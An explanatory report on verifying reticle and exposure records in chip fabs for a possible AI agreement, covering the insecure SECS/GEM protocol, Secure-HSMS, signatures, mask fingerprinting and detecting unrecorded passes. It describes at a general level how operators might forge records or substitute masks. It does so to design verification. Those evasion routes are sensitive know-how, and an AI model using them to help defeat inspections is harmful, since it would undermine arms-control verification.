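Scanners and hosts exchange messages under a family of SEMI standards called SECS/GEM. E5 sets the format of the messages, and E30 describes how a machine should behave, including which events it reports and which commands it accepts. In 1980 SEMI released a version for serial cables, and in 1995 it added HSMS (High-Speed SECS Message Services), which uses an ordinary computer network and is now the dominant method. HSMS can carry the reticle events in E109 to the host.

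Every message has a stream number for its general subject and a function number for its exact purpose. For example, a machine sends an event report (stream 6, function 11) when something happens, such as the end of a job, and the host acknowledges it with function 12. Each message has a short header containing these numbers and a transaction number, which the receiver uses to match a reply to its request. A machine accepts one host at a time on a connection, and the two may stay connected for weeks.

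The fab's engineers decide which data go into each event report, and they can get this wrong. The host can attach any variable to any event, even an unrelated one, according to PDF Solutions, a software company whose staff help lead SEMI's work on these standards. Suppose the report at the end of a job includes the ID of the reticle on the stage, but the scanner sends the report after it has loaded the next reticle. The record would then give the wrong reticle for the lot without anyone having falsified it. SEMI's committee has approved work on a setting that would make machines flag such combinations as errors. A verifier should keep the report definitions along with the reports, and ask about any change to the definitions.

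### What an intruder could do

HSMS has no security features. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), which proposes a secure version, says that HSMS messages are open to spying, tampering and impersonation. The machine and the host cannot authenticate each other, so if no host is connected, any software with the right connection details can connect to the machine. A fab can protect the traffic with a virtual private network.

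Laghari, Manickam and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks and Vociferous Implications on SECS/GEM Communications in Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*, tested this in practice with three kinds of attack. They used one computer to emulate a host and another to emulate a factory machine, and connected an attacker's computer to the same network switch. A denial-of-service attack cuts the host off from the machine. A replay attack captures a genuine message and sends it again, perhaps with different contents. A false data attack inserts invented data that the receiver cannot distinguish from real data. The researchers ran two versions of each attack at least 20 times, and every attempt succeeded.

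The experiment shows that the protocol has no defence against an attacker who is already inside the network. It does not show how hard it would be to break into a working fab, because it used no real fab equipment and the attacker started inside the network. Laghari and colleagues also point out that one of the attacks can be recognised afterwards. If a forged command disconnects a machine, a careful investigation at the host will show that the host never sent the command.

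A verifier could use the same comparison on reticle records, since a message altered in transit would leave different IDs in the scanner's log and the host's log. This works against an intruder who controls only the network, but not against an operator, who can edit both logs.

### Secure-HSMS

SEMI's proposed remedy, document 7428, adds Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. Rubow (2025), in *North America Information & Control Committee Fall 2025 Update*, gives its planned number as E37.3. The two computers would open a normal network connection, then use TLS to check certificates (digital documents tying a public key to a name) and agree on encryption keys. They would start the usual HSMS session only after these steps. The messages would keep their present format, so existing software would need few changes.

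The task force hoped to have the standard approved by February 2026, but the first version failed that month because it lacked details on how to validate certificates. No voter objected to the use of TLS, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026). A second version failed in May on a minor procedural point, while members were still debating how much the standard should say about errors during authentication. SEMI (2026) then authorised a third version, 7428B. Members were to vote on it between 19 August and 18 September 2026, and the committee was to decide the result at its October meeting.

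Approval of the secure version of HSMS would not protect the machines already in fabs. SEMI notes that host software from 2000 can still work with a machine from 2025, and this compatibility will let fabs go on using the unprotected version for years. SEMI intends the secure version as an alternative, not a compulsory replacement. A verifier would therefore have to require it specifically, though only on the lithography scanners and the machines that store reticles.

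Academic researchers have also proposed remedies. *ES-SECS/GEM* adds authentication and checks each message's integrity. In its tests, machines connected only to authorised equipment and discarded forged messages, and the method needed less processing time and control overhead than the other security mechanisms compared.

Any sensible method should need little computing power. If a scanner sent 14,000 event reports a day, or about one every six seconds, a 64-byte digital signature on each would add 0.9 megabytes a day. An ordinary computer can produce thousands of such signatures a second.

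Changing the software on a production machine is likely to cost more. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026), an article by Fahad Golra of the equipment software company Agileo Automation, warns that a patch that is harmless in an office may affect a fab machine's timing or the stability of its process. A fab would want to retest every scanner after adding a security feature, and it would lose production during the tests. This is a good reason for the scanner's maker to build the feature in.

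### Securing the machine and its data

TLS protects messages in transit but not the computers that send them. SEMI E187 partly addresses this by setting cybersecurity requirements for fab equipment, so that suppliers deliver machines without malware and follow good security practice. The standard originated in Taiwan, where a computer virus at TSMC had caused what Laghari and colleagues describe as the biggest information security breach in the island's history. Rubow considers E187 and a related standard, E188, out of date. Work to update E187 is under way in Taiwan, but the companies that were supposed to use E188 have withdrawn their support.

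A verifier may find a third standard, E191, more useful, because it covers what a machine reports about its own computers after delivery. At first it covered little more than the operating system's name and version. A recent revision added installed updates and components, and a further proposal would add running programs, open network ports, local user accounts and firewall status. A verifier would want an explanation for a new administrator account or an unfamiliar program on a scanner's computer. But the same computer compiles the list, so anyone with full control of the computer could leave the new program out.

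Fabs can also ignore much of the available advice. On 2 December 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) released a second draft of its cybersecurity profile for chip manufacturing, with changes clarifying that the profile is voluntary. An AI agreement would need to make the measures it relied on compulsory.

Many machines have a second data connection, called EDA or Interface A, that lets analysis software collect detailed data without going through the host. SEMI E132 governs access to it. A client program must authenticate itself before doing anything else, and the machine can limit which data and functions each client may use. More than one client can collect data from the same machine.

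With its own account on each scanner, a verifier could receive reticle events directly and compare them with the host's records. To hide a changed ID in the host's database, an operator would then also have to change what the scanner sent to the verifier. In February 2026 SEMI's committee approved an addition to E132 that notifies clients when a security certificate changes, according to SEMI's *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2026). An unexpected notification could mean that a different computer has taken the scanner's place on the network.

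### What a secure channel leaves open

TLS and E132 would stop an intruder on the network from posing as a scanner or altering its reports, but they would not stop the fab operator from falsifying records. The operator controls the host and the database, so the host can receive one reticle ID and write another in the record that the verifier will see. The operator also has administrator access to the scanner, and if someone uses that access to make the scanner report a false ID, TLS will transmit the false ID unchanged.

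Certificates do not solve this if the operator issues them. The operator's computer department could give a second machine a valid certificate in the name of Scanner 17, and the verifier's software would accept reports from either one. The experiment by Laghari and colleagues showed that a fairly ordinary program can play a factory machine's part in the exchange. To prevent such impersonation, someone other than the operator would have to issue the certificates, and the matching private keys would have to stay where the operator could not copy them.

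The operator could not prove its honesty by saving the encrypted traffic. After the initial exchange, TLS protects messages with keys that both ends share. The host can confirm that a message came from the scanner, because nobody else has the keys and the host did not write the message itself. A verifier who looks at the saved traffic later cannot confirm this, because the host could have used the shared keys to write both sides of the conversation.

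A digital signature avoids this problem because the host cannot make one without the scanner's private key. The signature also stays with the record when the record moves between databases. The record therefore needs its own signature to be useful as evidence, even if the channel is encrypted.

HSMS messages are currently unencrypted, so a verifier's device attached to the network cable could copy a scanner's reports before the host received them. If the fab turned on TLS encryption, the device would collect only data it couldn't read. The verifier would therefore need its own connection to the scanner, or signed copies of the reports, before agreeing to the change.

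### Where to sign a record

A signature proves that a particular key signed a particular record. What else it proves depends on who controls the key, and on what the signing device can observe:

| Place of signing | Who would hold the key | What the device can observe | How a false ID could still get a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Operator | Scanner's messages, lot's route | Operator signs any entry it likes |
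| Scanner controller | Scanner's maker | Job, reticle's location, image, exposures | Someone alters the software or the reader's signal |
| ID reader | Reader's maker or verifier | Code on the plate, time of reading | Scanner exposes a plate that did not pass the reader |
| Separate device | Verifier | Network messages, or the plate if the device has its own camera | Operator blocks the device or controls what reaches it |

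Suppose the operator exposes a lot with an unregistered reticle whose code is X4P8T1 but wants the record to show K7Q2M9, the registered reticle in the earlier example.

If the host signs the records, the operator can falsely enter K7Q2M9 and the signature will still be valid. The signature has some use, because the operator could not later blame the entry on a hacker without admitting that it had lost control of its key. But the verifier would need other evidence to discover that the entry was false.

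The scanner controller, the computer that runs the machine, is a much better place to sign the record. It would receive the ID X4P8T1 from the reader and sign a record containing that ID before sending it to the host. If the host then changed the ID to K7Q2M9, the signature would no longer match. The controller also has the details needed for a complete pass record, such as the image size and the number of fields.

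The operator would have to interfere with the scanner itself to get a false record from the controller. A security chip could make that difficult. The maker would put the private key in the chip, which signs records without ever releasing the key. Many laptops already contain a chip like this. As the computer starts, it hashes each program and stores the results in the chip. The chip can then refuse to sign if the hashes differ from those of the approved software, or can include them in a signed statement for the verifier to check.

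This check covers the software but not the settings, so the signed record should also include any setting that affects identification, such as permission to type in an ID. Golra notes that updates, remote support and local repairs can move a machine away from its approved configuration, so the verifier would need a current list of approved software from the maker and a rule for exposures made while a scanner was waiting for an update.

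Even unaltered controller software could sign a false reading of K7Q2M9 if someone replaced the code reader or put a device on the cable between the reader and the controller. A reader with its own key would prevent this. It would sign the code and the time as soon as it read the plate, and the controller could check the signature before accepting the ID.

A signature from the reader alone would be weak evidence, however, because the reader has no information about wafers. The signature can establish that a plate with a certain code passed the reader at 03:05, but not that the scanner used that plate for the next lot. In a machine with a vacuum library, 20 lots might depend on that one reading.

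The two signatures work better together. The reader signs the reading, and the controller puts the signed reading into the pass record, adds the plate's movements since the reading, and signs the whole record. If different organisations hold the two keys, the operator has to defeat both signatures to falsify a record. At 320,000 passes a month, two 64-byte signatures per pass would add about 41 megabytes, a quarter of the size of the records.

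The security chip should also number the signed records consecutively. Otherwise the operator could withhold a record without the verifier noticing. If a scanner's records for a day run from 5,001 to 5,107 and number 5,046 is missing, the verifier knows which one to ask for.

A verifier that used its own device would not need to trust anyone else's key. On the network, the device could only copy what the scanner sends, including a false report, but a small camera on the path to the reticle stage could read the code directly. The camera would have to work without shedding particles or getting in the robot's way, and in an EUV scanner it would have to work in a vacuum or look in through a window. The scanner's maker would almost certainly have to design the space for it. Operators would worry about a foreign camera so close to their customers' designs, so the verifier could offer a device that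 sends out only the code, the time and a signature.

All of these signatures concern the code, so none of them would reveal a registered code copied onto the unregistered plate.

### The scanner's maker as a trusted party

Signing in the controller gives the scanner's maker a great deal of power, because the maker would install the keys, write the software and decide which versions were genuine. It could supply a version that signed false records, either to help an operator or because a government ordered it to. A verifier who distrusts the operator might reasonably distrust the operator's supplier too.

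The main reason to doubt that the maker would help an operator cheat is that it has little to gain. The operator would get the hidden chips, but the maker would get only the goodwill of one customer. The maker also sells to that customer's competitors, who would have cause to complain if it helped one fab cheat. If the fraud came to light, the maker could lose export licences and the trust of every other government in the agreement. The arrangement would also be simple for EUV, because only ASML sells the machines.

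I think this reply is persuasive for a Dutch scanner in a fab whose government is on the other side of the agreement.

The scanner maker's independence is a weaker safeguard where the maker depends heavily on a few customers, as ASML does on TSMC, its partner in the larger-mask project. It offers no protection if the scanner and the fab come from the same country and that country wants to cheat. China, for example, is developing its own lithography machines, and a verifier could not treat a Chinese maker as independent of a Chinese state programme. In that case, the verifier would need to hold the key to the ID reader or install its own device.

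A state may also suspect that a foreign maker would use its access to spy on the fab or to fabricate evidence of a violation. Because the reader has a separate key, the maker could not produce a complete false record alone. The parties could examine the signing software together and test it by loading reticles with known codes and checking the signed records.

Scanner makers already have some remote control over their machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV scanners it had sold to TSMC, and had assured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. EUV scanners also need frequent servicing and spare parts, so an operator who shut the maker out would struggle to keep them running for long.

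A maker that can stop a scanner cannot necessarily see which reticle it is using. Golra describes fab equipment in general as remotely maintained, and says a fab should record and control remote sessions. A fab has good reason to limit the data that leaves the building during such a session. A verifier would need a contract between the maker and the fab that specified which reticle data the maker received and how long it kept them.

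An operator could also disconnect the scanner from outside networks. The maker would notice the lost connection but would not know what the scanner did while offline. Signed, numbered records would partly solve this, because the scanner could store them and send them once it was reconnected. The agreement could limit how long a scanner may stay offline before an inspector visits, and the maker could refuse spare parts to a fab that exceeded the limit.

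## A registered code on an unregistered mask

Even if the scanner signs its reading of the code K7Q2M9 and every computer in the fab stores that reading unaltered, the record can mislead a verifier when the plate doesn't match its registry entry. The operator might have had a mask shop copy the registered code onto a second plate, or might have changed the pattern on the registered one. The code reader can't detect either, because it never scans the circuit pattern.

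### What a substitute plate would need

A substitute mask with a different circuit would let the operator print a chip the agreement limits while the records show a permitted one. A few edits to a registered mask could do the same if the two chips differ only slightly, for example in the connections that switch on part of the circuit. An exact duplicate, with the same code and pattern, is less useful inside the declared fab because the records would still count its passes correctly. But the operator could use it for exposures that leave no record, or send it to another fab.

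To make a substitute mask, the operator needs a mask shop that can write masks of the required quality. Some chip makers have their own. Editing an existing mask is easier, because mask shops already have repair machines that add or remove tiny pieces of the absorbing film to correct defects. The standard alignment marks are easy to reproduce, but the operator would also have to give the scanner the right corrections for the new mask.

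A consistent history is harder to maintain, because the operator has to keep one of the two plates where no sensor will report the shared ID. Mask shops also inspect reticles after writing, after repair and before shipping, and fabs inspect them on arrival and during use, according to *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection*, a 2020 KLA talk by Juschkin, Wack and Westphal. If the fab keeps the images, a verifier could look for a sudden change between two of them. Particles can land on a reticle or be cleaned off between inspections, but a repaired spot should still be there the next time.

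The available checks differ in what they can detect and in how much of the design they expose:

| Check | Different circuit | Small edit | Exact duplicate | What the inspector learns about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection of the plate | Yes | Yes, if large enough to see | No | The whole layer |
| Inspection of sampled areas | Yes | Only if the sample includes it | No | The sampled areas |
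| Map of blank defects (EUV only) | Yes, if on another blank | No | Probably | Almost nothing |
| Placement errors on the plate | Yes, if on another plate | No | Probably | Nothing, if the points lie outside the circuit |
| Measurements on wafers | Yes | Only at the places measured | Possibly | The places measured |
| Marks printed on the chip | Only if the marks differ | No | No | Nothing |

### Inspecting the whole pattern

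A mask inspection machine takes images of the entire pattern and reports every apparent defect. SPTS, a KLA subsidiary, lists two methods for KLA's current mask shop machines. Die-to-die inspection compares two copies of a chip on the same plate, and die-to-database inspection compares the images with the design data.

A verifier needs to compare the mask with the design data, because two copies of a chip on the same mask would match each other even if the design were unregistered. A mask that holds a single H100-sized chip also has no second copy. The inspector would check that the hash of the operator's pattern file matches the registry, then load the file into the inspection machine.

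Mask shops already do this routinely, but it is slow. Juschkin and colleagues assume five hours and at least 20 to 30 trillion pixels per mask in their calculations for a future EUV inspection machine. If those pixels cover a full-size pattern, each is a little over 20 nanometres wide on the mask. The finest lines in the calculations are 14 nanometres wide on the wafer, or 56 on the mask, so the machine should easily detect a missing wire.

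The earlier sampling example called for 299 passes a month. If the verifier inspected a plate for each one, the work would take:

299 × 5 hours = 1,495 hours

Juschkin and colleagues consider 85% the minimum acceptable availability for a mask shop's machines. At that level, each machine would be available for about 620 of the 730 hours in a month, so the verifier would need three. The parties to an international agreement could afford that, but the fab would lose the use of each plate for most of a working shift.

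Frequent inspection also puts the masks at some risk. One KLA inspection tool adds fewer than 0.1 particles per inspection, so ten inspections could add one particle. EUV light can also damage the mirror layers, and Juschkin and colleagues require that 25 inspections change a mask's reflectivity by less than 0.1%.

Secrecy may be the larger obstacle, since the inspection machine needs the complete design of the layer. The verifier could keep the machine in a sealed room and set it to report only the number of mismatches. Both sides would then have to trust the machine. They could test it with plates that contain known errors, without telling its operators which plates these are.

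### Inspecting part of the pattern

An inspector who wants a quicker answer could look at small, randomly chosen patches. If the patches cover a fraction *f* of the pattern and the plate differs from the registered design at *k* scattered places, the chance of finding at least one difference is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a full scan takes five hours, scanning 1% of the plate (*f* = 0.01) takes three minutes, plus the time to load and align it. The inspector then has a 95% chance of catching a plate that differs in 300 places, but only a 10% chance if it differs in ten. Even a tiny sample would reveal a plate for a different chip, because it would differ almost everywhere, but the inspector would usually miss a single edit.

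The inspector can improve these odds by using knowledge of the design. If certain connections turn a permitted chip into a limited one, the registry can list their positions and the inspector can always check those positions. The choice of other patches should stay secret until the operator has handed over the plate. Sampling also exposes less of the design, although the operator might object to the areas an inspector most wants to see.

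Inspection machines can already go to a chosen position on a plate, so the idea needs little new technology. But there seems to be no published test of how well sampled inspection detects a substituted or edited mask. The formula also assumes that the machine detects every difference in the patches it scans.

### Defects in EUV blanks

Neither full nor partial inspection can distinguish an exact duplicate from the original, because both have the right pattern. The verifier needs some accidental property of the plate to tell them apart. An EUV reticle has such a property even before the mask shop writes anything on it.

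The reticle starts as a blank, a flat plate with the mirror layers already in place. Most blanks have a few pits, bumps or buried particles that the mask shop can't easily repair, so it hides them. *Comprehensive extreme ultraviolet blank defect avoidance system* (Hurt, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that sorts the defects by severity and calculates how far to shift and rotate the whole circuit pattern so that the absorber covers the serious ones. It does this for every unused blank in stock, so the mask writer's operator can choose the one with the lowest risk. The system has worked in pilot production.

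The mask shop therefore already has a map of each blank's defects, which a registry could use as a fingerprint. Onoue, Hamamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Development of fiducial marks on EUV blanks for defect mitigation process*, found that repeated inspections located defects to within 100 nanometres. The reference marks on the blank were repeatable to within 2 nanometres. If defects fall at random over the pattern area, the chance that one defect on another blank lies within 100 nanometres of a given position is:

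π × (0.0001 mm)² ÷ (104 mm × 132 mm) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²

Real defects are probably less random than this, since a faulty machine may damage every blank in the same place. Even so, two or three matches at this precision would be strong evidence of the same blank.

The inspector also has to find the defects again on the finished reticle. In *High-precision and cost-effective EUV reticle defect registration with integrated grid matching*, Portnichenko, Oezdogan and colleagues (2021) examined blanks at several stages of production and could still measure the defects' coordinates reliably after the absorber was applied. The optics company ZEISS advertises a machine, PROVE, that locates blank defects on EUV reticles. The inspector would need to check only the mapped positions, which should be much faster than scanning the whole plate.

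All this work is about keeping defects from printing. Nobody appears to have tested whether an inspector could match a finished reticle to its blank in a collection of defect maps. The worst defects would be under the absorber, where they may be harder to see, and a blank with no detectable defects, which suppliers are trying to make, would have no fingerprint.

A forger could try to imitate the defects. Onoue and colleagues made some of their reference marks by cutting into the mirror layers with an ion beam, so artificial pits are possible. A natural defect that starts below the mirror layers disturbs the layers above it, and a cut from the surface would not reproduce that disturbance exactly. The verifier would have to test whether its instruments could detect the difference.

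The blank's supplier should send the map directly to the registry, before the mask shop receives the blank. The map contains no information about the circuit, though anyone who knows which defects the mask shop hid can infer that absorber covers those few points. The method's main limitation is that it doesn't cover deep-ultraviolet reticles, which fabs still use for most layers of an advanced chip.

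### Placement errors on the plate

Both kinds of reticle have small errors in the pattern itself. A mask writer draws the pattern with electron beams, and every feature ends up a nanometre or so from its intended position. A registration machine measures these displacements.

Part of the error comes from the design of the mask writer. *A review of mask errors on a variety of pattern generators* (Ye, Berglund and colleagues, 1995) reports more than 100,000 measurements of the same test mask made on six writers. Most of the errors repeated across the plate at intervals characteristic of the machine. These regular errors could help a verifier work out which machine made a plate, but they might be much the same on two plates from the same machine, so the verifier needs the random errors to tell those plates apart.

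*Improving mask metrology for semiconductor manufacture*, an SPIE article by Klaus-Dieter Roeth of KLA-Tencor, separates the random errors from the mask writer's regular local pattern. The random part was 1.6 nanometres at 3σ (three standard deviations), meaning that about 99.7% of the random errors were smaller than that. The regular pattern was 1.9 nanometres, measured as half the range between the extremes. Neither the regular pattern nor the 3σ figure changed when Roeth's team turned the mask by 90 degrees, a sign that the errors were on the mask and did not come from the measuring machine.

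Measurement noise was lower. In Semiconductor Digest's *45nm node registration metrology for EUV reticles*, engineers measured 81 sites on each of two EUV masks 20 times. The 3σ noise was below 0.9 nanometres at the worst site and below 0.6 nanometres on average.

#### A worked example

Suppose the mask shop measures the errors at 52 points on the registered plate and sends the results to the registry. An inspector later measures the same points on the plate in the fab and subtracts one set of errors from the other. If it is the registered plate, only measurement noise remains. If it is a different plate made by the same writer from the same data, the regular errors cancel out, but the random errors of both plates remain along with the noise.

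As a cautious assumption, take the worst site's noise for every point, and assume that Roeth's 1.6 nanometres already includes noise of that size. Dividing by three gives standard deviations of 0.30 nanometres for the noise and 0.53 for the random error and noise together. The typical difference between the two sets is then:

Same plate: √(0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.42 nm

Different plates: √(0.53² + 0.53²) ≈ 0.75 nm

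The inspector can learn very little from one point, because a difference of 0.6 nanometres could easily come from either case. But 52 points give 104 differences, one across and one up for each point. Lining up the two sets uses four of them, for the shift in each direction, the magnification and the rotation, which leaves 100. The inspector squares these, averages them and takes the square root. The result will usually be within about 7% of the typical value for its case, so the two cases hardly overlap. With a limit of 0.55 nanometres, the inspector would wrongly reject the registered plate about once in 30,000 tests, and wrongly accept a different one about as rarely.

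| Points measured | Chance of each kind of mistake |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 27 |
| 27 | 1 in 430 |
| 52 | 1 in 30,000 |

Measuring several dozen points is no great burden. Laske, Whittey and colleagues, who measured thousands of points on one reticle, report in *In-depth overlay contribution analysis of a poly-layer reticle* that mask shops typically judge a plate on 30 to 300. Many of the usual points are standard targets in the margins between chips, so the inspector could use them without seeing any of the circuit.

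Better mask writers make identification harder. According to ZEISS, today's best machines place patterns to within 1 nanometre. If the random error and the measurement noise were each 0.5 nanometres at 3σ, the inspector would need about 140 points to reach the same confidence. The inspector would also need more points if the operator had tried to reproduce the registered plate's errors in the copy. The mask writer would still add new random errors, and with the original figures about 125 points would be enough to reveal them.

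#### What the example assumes

The calculation is valid only if the random errors differ each time the machine writes the same data. If some of them repeat, the two plates will be more alike than the example allows. No published study seems to have tested this on pairs of plates for identification. Such a test would be fairly easy. A mask shop could write several plates from one file, and a laboratory could measure them twice without knowing which was which.

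The inspector must also compare the plates point by point rather than rely on the single figure for overall error that mask makers often report. Roeth gives an example in which 700 sites on one mask had a 3σ error of 4.9 nanometres, but one selection of 170 of those sites gave 3.9 and another gave 6.1. The overall figure for one plate could therefore change with the choice of sites, and two different plates could have the same figure.

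Cleaning or a new pellicle may also bend a plate slightly after the mask shop measures it. Bending displaces neighbouring points by similar amounts, so software could remove most of the effect if the verifier measured a few more points. The mask shop and the verifier will probably use different registration machines as well. Beyer, Bläsing and colleagues (2013), in *Fleet matching performance for multiple registration measurement tools*, studied how closely several such machines agree. The verifier could measure the same reference plate on both machines and subtract any constant difference.

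Like the map of blank defects, placement errors identify the plate but don't show that its pattern is still intact. An edit to a few connections would leave the errors elsewhere unchanged. The registry would therefore need a full inspection at the start and occasionally afterward, with quick fingerprint checks in between.

### Evidence on the wafer

Every check on the plate applies only to the plate the inspector receives, so an operator with two plates could print last month's wafers with one and hand over the other. Inspectors could make this harder by arriving unannounced and asking for the plate in the scanner at that moment. To check past passes, they need evidence from the wafers.

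If the substitute mask has a different circuit, the inspector can easily detect it by photographing a few places on the wafer with an electron microscope and comparing them with the registered design. This works best soon after the exposure, while the layer is still on top. In a finished chip, a laboratory has to remove the later layers one at a time to reach it, which destroys the chip. The verifier could ask the fab to set aside one wafer from a randomly chosen lot after a randomly chosen layer, and the fab would lose only that wafer.

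#### Overlay

An exact duplicate leaves subtler evidence. The scanner shrinks the mask's errors along with the pattern, so a placement error of 1.6 nanometres on the mask becomes 0.4 nanometres on the wafer. Fabs measure errors of this size when they check overlay, the alignment of one layer with another.

van Haren, Steinert and colleagues (2022), in *Direct correlation between mask registration and on-wafer measurements for individual logic device*, report on a series of experiments that compared masks with the wafers they printed. They began with large alignment marks, measured on the masks with ZEISS's PROVE and on the wafers with the scanner's own sensor. The R² was about 0.96, which means that the mask measurements accounted for about 96% of the variation on the wafers. They then used smaller overlay targets on etched wafers, and R² was still about 0.92.

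The latest experiment measured individual circuit features using an electron microscope with a large field of view. The placement errors were only about half a nanometre on the wafer, but the correlation still held. The measurements also showed stripes on the wafer that came from how the mask writer had drawn the mask.

This is encouraging for a verifier because it shows that very small errors in a mask carry over to the wafer. But van Haren and colleagues knew which masks they had used and were trying to predict overlay, not to tell which of two nearly identical masks had printed a wafer. The stripes may not distinguish such masks, since two made on the same mask writer could have similar stripes.

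A verifier would also have to separate the plate's errors from everything else that moves a feature. The plate's errors repeat in every field but random errors vary, so averaging measurements of a point over 80 fields reduces the random errors about ninefold. Errors in the scanner's optics also repeat, so the verifier would have to measure them with a known reticle and subtract them.

Overlay involves two plates, one for each layer. If it doesn't match the prediction, either plate could be the wrong one, and the verifier would have to compare both layers with a third to find out which.

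The pellicle also complicates matching a wafer to its mask, because it adds errors as the reticle moves during the exposure. A measurement of the stationary mask does not include these errors. In *Intra-field mask-to-mask overlay, separating the mask writing from the dynamic pellicle contribution*, van Haren, Steinert and colleagues (2018) put a pellicle on only one of two masks, and the match between mask and wafer got worse. They found a way to measure the pellicle's effect and restored the match by subtracting it. A verifier would need to know which pellicle was on the mask for each pass.

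Fabs already measure overlay on many of their wafers, so this check could use existing data at almost no cost. But the operator could alter those data, so the verifier would eventually want to measure some wafers itself. It would have to do this before the fab cuts them up, because the saw destroys the strips between chips, where many overlay targets are.

#### Line width

The widths of printed features offer similar evidence. If a contact hole on the reticle is slightly too large, the hole it prints will tend to be too large in every field. Lyons, Wallow and colleagues measured arrays of contact holes for memory chips on an EUV reticle and on a wafer printed with it (*Extreme ultraviolet lithography reticle local CD uniformity correlation to wafer local CD*, 2022). They wanted to know how accurately they could calculate the reticle's share of the variation in hole size from the wafer alone.

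For EUV contact holes, a realistic 3σ variation in size is 1.7 nanometres from the reticle and 2.6 nanometres from chance effects during exposure. In a single field, the chance variation would obscure the reticle's contribution. Averaging over 80 fields reduces the chance variation to about 0.3 nanometres, and the individual holes that are too large or too small on the reticle should then stand out.

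Lyons and colleagues studied how much hole sizes varied, and that amount could be the same for two plates from the same mask shop. Identifying a plate would require a list of which holes were large and which were small that matched it better than its duplicate. As with overlay, this use seems plausible but is untested. An electron microscope would need to image the same few hundred holes in dozens of fields, which takes longer than an optical overlay measurement and reveals a small part of the circuit.

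### Marks printed on the chip

A much easier check uses marks that people can read. Chip designers often put a few letters or numbers in a corner of each layer to show its name and revision. Unlike the reticle's code, these marks print on every wafer, and an inspector with a microscope could check them in minutes.

A registry could also require each plate to carry its own serial number in the margin of the printed field. Two legitimate copies of the same mask would print different numbers on wafers, so the inspector could see which copy the fab had used. The number would reveal nothing about the circuit, and adding it to a new mask would cost almost nothing.

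Such marks would reveal many mistakes, including a plate with an outdated revision, as well as careless attempts at deception, so a wrong mark on the wafer is a good reason to investigate. But the mark is part of the pattern, and a mask shop that makes a substitute can write the same letters in the same place. A matching mark is therefore weak evidence that the registered mask was used.

Hidden marks are somewhat better. In the photomask patent by Karve and colleagues, authentic masks include hard-to-detect features that print on the wafer along with the circuit. If the manufacturer uses another mask, these features should be missing or wrong. This could work against a manufacturer that redraws the circuit without knowing about the features. It would not work against anyone with the complete pattern file, including an operator that makes its own masks, because copying the file also copies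 the hidden features.

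## Exposures that leave no record

Sampling the committed records cannot reveal a missing pass, so evidence of an omission has to come from elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has long looked for such evidence. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) says the agency has to verify that countries' reports are both correct and complete.

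The number of layers in a chip makes omissions harder to hide. If a lot's records include layers 40 and 42 but not 41, the gap is obvious, so an operator gains nothing by leaving out one pass. To hide a lot completely, it has to leave out all 80 of the lot's passes, on many different scanners. If an independent check had only a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one would be:

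1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

This assumes the chances are independent. If the operator had one way to defeat the check on every scanner, 80 passes would be no easier to notice than one.

### How a pass can go missing

A scanner can run from a job file stored on the machine while disconnected from the host. Fabs need this option during network faults and maintenance. The scanner still keeps its own log, and the signed, numbered records proposed earlier would cover these offline passes.

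An operator could also delete a record before committing to the day's hash, but this would leave a gap in the record numbers. An exposure gets a number only if the scanner creates a record of it, which an older scanner or one with altered software might not do.

An undeclared scanner inside a declared fab is a harder case because the verifier has no sequence of numbers to check. The 40 secret lots in the earlier example needed 3,200 passes, about a month's work for one of the fab's 100 scanners. One machine could not print every layer of an advanced chip, but a few extra machines could. Scanner makers know how many machines they have sold, but not necessarily where each one is now.

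Finally, wafers can leave the declared fab, have some of their layers exposed elsewhere, and come back. This is often innocent, since a company with several fabs on one site may share equipment between them. The lot would appear to skip those layers in the declared fab's records, and the verifier would need the other fab's records to account for them.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

For example, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), describes two fabs at SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced chips, joined by a bridge with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. For production, the two buildings are effectively one fab.

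US export rules treated the two buildings as separate facilities. One, which worked on advanced chips for AI, was on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. The other could import equipment that the first could not, because it supposedly ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues clearly believe that the restricted production line benefited from the equipment next door. Their evidence is the bridge between the buildings and the strong incentive to use it. They do not document any wafer that crossed for this purpose.

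The parties to an AI agreement could make the same mistake by declaring only one of the two buildings. The simplest solution is to treat everything the track connects as one facility and require records from every scanner in it. If the parties cannot agree on that, the verifier could count the wafer carriers crossing the bridge in each direction, which is a convenient place to count because all the traffic passes through a narrow space.

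Other arrangements have no such choke point. Patel and colleagues also describe a company that was free to import equipment and was building its clean room across the street from a restricted chip maker. A van could carry wafers between the two in sealed carriers. They add that equipment can go to a warehouse first and later move into any fab, so a delivery record does not show where a scanner ended up.

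### Counts from outside the reticle system

A secret pass fires the scanner's light source and moves its stages. It also uses electricity, a wafer and some resist, the light-sensitive coating. A verifier can compare each of these with the pass records. The last column gives rough estimates for the fab in the earlier example, which starts 100,000 wafers a month:

| Count | Who holds the data | Protection | Discrepancy it could reveal |
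|---|---|---|---|
| Light-source pulses | Light-source supplier and operator | Signed, time-stamped log sent by the supplier | About 1,000 passes from monthly totals, or one pass from detailed data |
| Stage or shutter movements | Operator, or verifier with its own sensor | Vibration sensor in a sealed case | One pass |
| Wafer starts | Operator and wafer suppliers | Delivery records straight from suppliers, surprise stock counts | A few hundred wafers a month |
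| Resist use | Operator and resist suppliers | Delivery records straight from suppliers | Perhaps 5% of exposures |
| Power draw | Operator and electricity company | Sealed meter on each scanner | Several minutes of work by one scanner |
| Finished wafers | Operator, test and packaging plants | Counts at packaging plants and fab exits | One lot, if it goes through a monitored exit |

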